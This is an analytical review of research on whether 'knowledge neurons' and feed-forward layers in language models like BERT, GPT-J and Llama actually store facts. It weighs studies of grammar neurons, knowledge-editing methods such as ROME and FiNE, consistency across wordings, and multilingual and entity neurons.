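Niu and colleagues tested whether the search for knowledge neurons would also find neurons for something that isn't a fact. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which the model has to prefer "those" to "that". For each of 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", they built 1,000 sentences and ran the same integrated-gradients search that Dai's group used.

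They chose two neurons. One appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and never for the singular words. The other appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that" (88% and 81% according to the appendix), and never for the plural words. A third neuron appeared for at least 90% of the singular combinations and only 3% of those with "these", but they excluded it because it didn't separate singular from plural well, so the clean split between the chosen two is partly a result of selection by hand.

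The grammar neurons were about as localised as the neurons for facts. The search adjusts the share of prompts on which a neuron must score well. This threshold ended up between 62% and 78% for sets of sentences about determiners, and between 52% and 81% for a selection of factual relations. Both kinds of neuron were in BERT's top layers, which Niu and colleagues take as a sign that one mechanism handles grammar and facts. The shared location is weak evidence for this, because the search favours layers with a large effect on the output, whichever kind of prompt is used.

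Comparing two studies of GPT-2 gives better evidence that the search isn't specific to facts. Niu's group found five neurons for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and three of them are among the eight last-layer neurons that recurred on most of the factual prompts in *Darkness Visible*.

Zeroing BERT's plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural determiners tested, including words that the search hadn't used, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. So the neuron does more than link two particular words. But zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but is also correct with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues saw smaller shifts of this kind for words like "any" and "all", and concluded that the neuron follows word co-occurrence rather than a rule of grammar.

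These side effects are weaker evidence than they seem. A neuron directly raises the score of every word whose output vector points partly in the same direction as its own, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar output vectors. So even a neuron that represented plurality perfectly would probably affect "scattered" a little.

Zeroing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets. Whether the choice changes depends on the model's initial margin between the words as well as on the neurons. If "those" has a probability of 0.60 and "that" has 0.02, halving the first and doubling the second still leaves "those" far ahead. Other neurons can also pick up the same information from the plural noun in the sentence.

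### Does the case against knowledge follow?

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, partly because edits to knowledge neurons often fail to change facts. They cite tests by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues on two models and two collections of facts. The table gives the share of edits that produced the new answer.

| Model | ZsRE | CounterFact |
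|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J | 11.34% | 1.66% |

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports poor results for knowledge-neuron edits. In three newer tests, the edits scored between 17.1% and 21.3%, while the unedited models scored between 21.5% and 27.0%, so on average the edits didn't help.

However, a failed edit doesn't show that the neurons lacked the fact. Dai's group used a fixed multiple of the new word's vector, and the right multiple may differ between models. Pan and colleagues instead trained the change for each neuron and reached at least 99.8% with about 20 neurons per fact. But they also chose the neurons differently, so their success doesn't show that Dai's neurons would have worked with a better edit.

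Niu's group also bases its case on ROME, an editing method from Kevin Meng's group that changes a whole weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. They used it to change GPT-2 XL's recommendation for a "toothache" to "lawyer", but its recommendation for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia" was still "dentist". In larger tests on the same model, at least 96% of edits worked on the original wording. Only 52% carried over to a related expression, such as "linguist" for someone whose field is linguistics, and about 24% carried over to the reversed question. The last two figures were slightly higher for Llama 2 7B, at 58% and 33%.

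The dentist example is good evidence that the edit was too narrow. The intact model gave the same advice for all three expressions, so it must have connected each of them with dentists, and the edit changed only one connection. The reversed question is a less fair test. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", a true fact that the edit wasn't meant to erase. The model also still called Ottawa the capital of Canada, which is stronger evidence that the edit was too narrow.

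These results show that edits to feed-forward weights can create a narrow link between expressions. They don't show that the weights held only narrow links before, because the edit wrote new content for one wording. A more direct test would leave the weights unedited, zero the neurons selected for "Ireland", and check whether the model could still name the capital of "Éire" or "the Republic of Ireland".

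### Different wordings, different neurons

A neuron that holds a fact should matter however someone phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked whether different wordings led to the same neurons for 27,610 facts in three models. They gave each fact a consistency score:

$$CS=\frac{\text{number of neurons selected for two or more wordings}}{\text{number of neurons selected for any wording}}$$

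A fact counted as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. The table shows how many facts were inconsistent with the method of Dai's group, and how many were inconsistent with all three methods tested.

| Model | Dai's method | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% |

When an algorithm set the threshold from the data instead, all three methods agreed on 53% to 70% of facts. All three are versions of integrated gradients, which makes their agreement less impressive.

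A fact can also get a low score when some neurons matter for every wording. Suppose a fact has eight wordings, and the method selects five neurons for each. Two of the five are the same every time, and the other three are always new. That makes 26 different neurons, so the score is 2/26, or 0.077, and the fact counts as inconsistent. The filter that Dai's group used would have kept the two shared neurons and discarded the other 24. The low scores therefore show that most neurons selected for a single wording aren't tied to the fact in general, but they don't rule out that some are.

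Chen and colleagues next tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons selected for one wording. In Llama 3, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 out of 1 for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also raised perplexity by 105% and lowered the score for preserving answers to unrelated questions from 0.90 to 0.50.

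Part of this difference comes from how the group sorted the facts. If two wordings share no selected neurons, zeroing the neurons for one always leaves those for the other intact. But the answers to the other wordings also survived, so the zeroed neurons weren't necessary for them. The original BERT study lacked this kind of removal test on new wordings, and the selected neurons mostly failed it. However, erasure often failed even on the original wording, with scores of only 0.28 for consistent facts and 0.34 for inconsistent ones.

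The researchers also propose that attention selects which knowledge neurons the model uses for a given wording. They strengthened or weakened attention to token positions that had received a lot of it. This changed the activations of the wording's own knowledge neurons much more than those of random neurons or neurons selected for other wordings, and it also changed the probability of the answer. But information about Ireland reaches the last token only through attention, so weakening attention should affect neurons that respond to Ireland whether or not the model has several stores of the fact to choose from.

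### The gain from looking across wordings

To improve editing, Chen and colleagues changed how they selected neurons. They took each neuron's average score over the wordings, $\mu$, and subtracted a penalty for how much the score varied, $\sigma$:

$$\text{score}=0.7\mu-0.3\sigma$$

For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing these neurons gave an overall score of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the neurons of one wording and 0.42 for those of all wordings. The overall score is the average of success on the original wording, success on other wordings, and how well answers to unrelated questions are preserved. The paper reports the gains as 8% and 9%, but these are percentage points; the relative gains are about 19% and 21%. For consistent facts, the new selection made almost no difference, with a score of 0.48 compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the other two selections.

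This improvement counts against the group's conclusion that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact. The new selection raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30, while perplexity rose by only 9%. Even inconsistent facts therefore seem to have some neurons that matter for several wordings. The evidence would be stronger if the group had tested the neurons on wordings it hadn't used to select them.

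### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If a fact were stored in one place, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce. They located each fact by disrupting the subject's name in the prompt and then applying restoration. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately, and measured the rise in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

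Facts located near layer 6 by restoration were no easier to edit at that layer, which is ROME's usual target. The correlation between restoration results and editing success was −0.13 there and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so location could make little difference, and most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location should help most. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for restoration to explain, but restoration still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

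They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. For example, if layer 5 adds 6 to the score of "Dublin", an edit that makes layer 15 add 10 to the score of "Cork" can change the answer without changing the original fact. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The result applies to whole layers and mainly to restoration, so integrated gradients could still find the best neurons to edit. Pan and colleagues later found further support for the result when they ran ROME without its localisation step, and its success fell only from about 99% to 96% or 97% in three models.

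In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with attention heads. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true from false answers. With a simple edit, the chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$). But when they trained the edit to work as well as possible, random heads were often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well as training across all the heads.

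The simple edit favoured the chosen heads because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and design the edit. The fact-rewriting experiment in the original BERT study may have had a similar problem. Its fixed edit worked far better on knowledge neurons than on random ones, but a trained edit might have narrowed the gap. But truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a model may have more ways to become truthful than to learn that one city is a capital.

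### Editing about twenty neurons

Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for facts with their method, FiNE. For each token of the old answer, they ranked feed-forward neurons by their direct contribution to that token's score. They left out the last few layers, where edits tended to damage the model's fluency. They then trained a change to each selected neuron's $v_i$ so that the model would give the new answer, and repeated the training with random neurons.

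| Model and neurons edited | New answer produced | New answer under another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, selected | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J, random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, selected | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, selected | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

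In both Llama models, trained edits inserted the new answer almost as reliably through random neurons as through selected ones. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that the edited neurons held the fact. Selection also made only a small difference to how often other facts about the subject stayed unchanged. ROME left these facts unchanged in just 37% to 49% of cases, so FiNE's advantage over ROME on this measure must come mainly from something other than its choice of neurons, such as changing far fewer weights.

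The selected neurons had a larger lead, of 11 to 30 points, when the question used another name for the subject. This meets one of the conditions for holding a fact, but word associations could be a simpler explanation. When the group edited the citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde, the top neurons in GPT-J favoured words like "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Such neurons may help the model say "India" after any name that leads to it, while the link between Hegde and India is stored elsewhere.

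If so, the edit should also disturb the model's answers about other Indian citizens. The benchmark could hardly detect this, because only 0.9% of its prompts testing for unwanted changes were about a different subject. The edited models also did poorly on logical consequences of the new facts, scoring between 17.5% and 28.8%, at most 2.7 points above the unedited models.

### Neurons that respond to more than particular words

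The best evidence for the original interpretation, that these neurons hold facts, comes from tests that don't involve rewriting facts, such as the web-text test that Dai's group ran on BERT. Neurons that work in several languages would be stronger evidence, because a neuron that supports the same fact in English and Chinese can't just link two particular words.

In their earlier study of multilingual BERT and GPT models, Chen and colleagues searched for each fact's neurons in two languages and kept those that appeared in both lists. Most of these language-independent neurons were in the last one or two layers. The researchers suppressed these neurons and, separately, strengthened them. Each time, they divided the change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact. They added the two ratios, so neurons that affected both facts equally would score 2.

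| Neurons changed | English, BERT | English, GPT | Chinese, BERT | Chinese, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Selected in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Selected in each language, edited in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The shared neurons had a much more specific effect on Chinese facts than the other sets did. On English facts they scored only slightly above 2, and editing each language's neurons in turn worked better. Neurons selected in just one language had little specific effect in the other, which fits separate word associations better than a common store of facts.

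The Chinese results suggest that some neurons respond to more than particular words, but these neurons may not be specific to one fact. The unrelated fact was always of a different type, such as a birthplace when the target was a capital, so a neuron that helps with every capital in both languages would also score well. The comparison also lacks random neurons from the same layers.

Yona and colleagues found clearer evidence in neurons for people and places, which they selected by activation rather than gradients. They put each name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for neurons that were strongly and consistently active at the name's last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The top neuron stayed the same across most misspellings of "Barack Obama", across variants of "FBI", and across the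 names for Paris in several languages.

These neurons meet the condition about synonyms better than most knowledge neurons, but they seem to identify a subject rather than hold a fact about it. The Obama neuron, for example, may work like an index entry that later parts of the model need to retrieve his spouse or birthplace.

Some of the neurons may still respond to words rather than facts. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share the same top neuron, probably because the search used the last token of each name. The neuron passed the suppression test for Troy but not for Helen of Troy.
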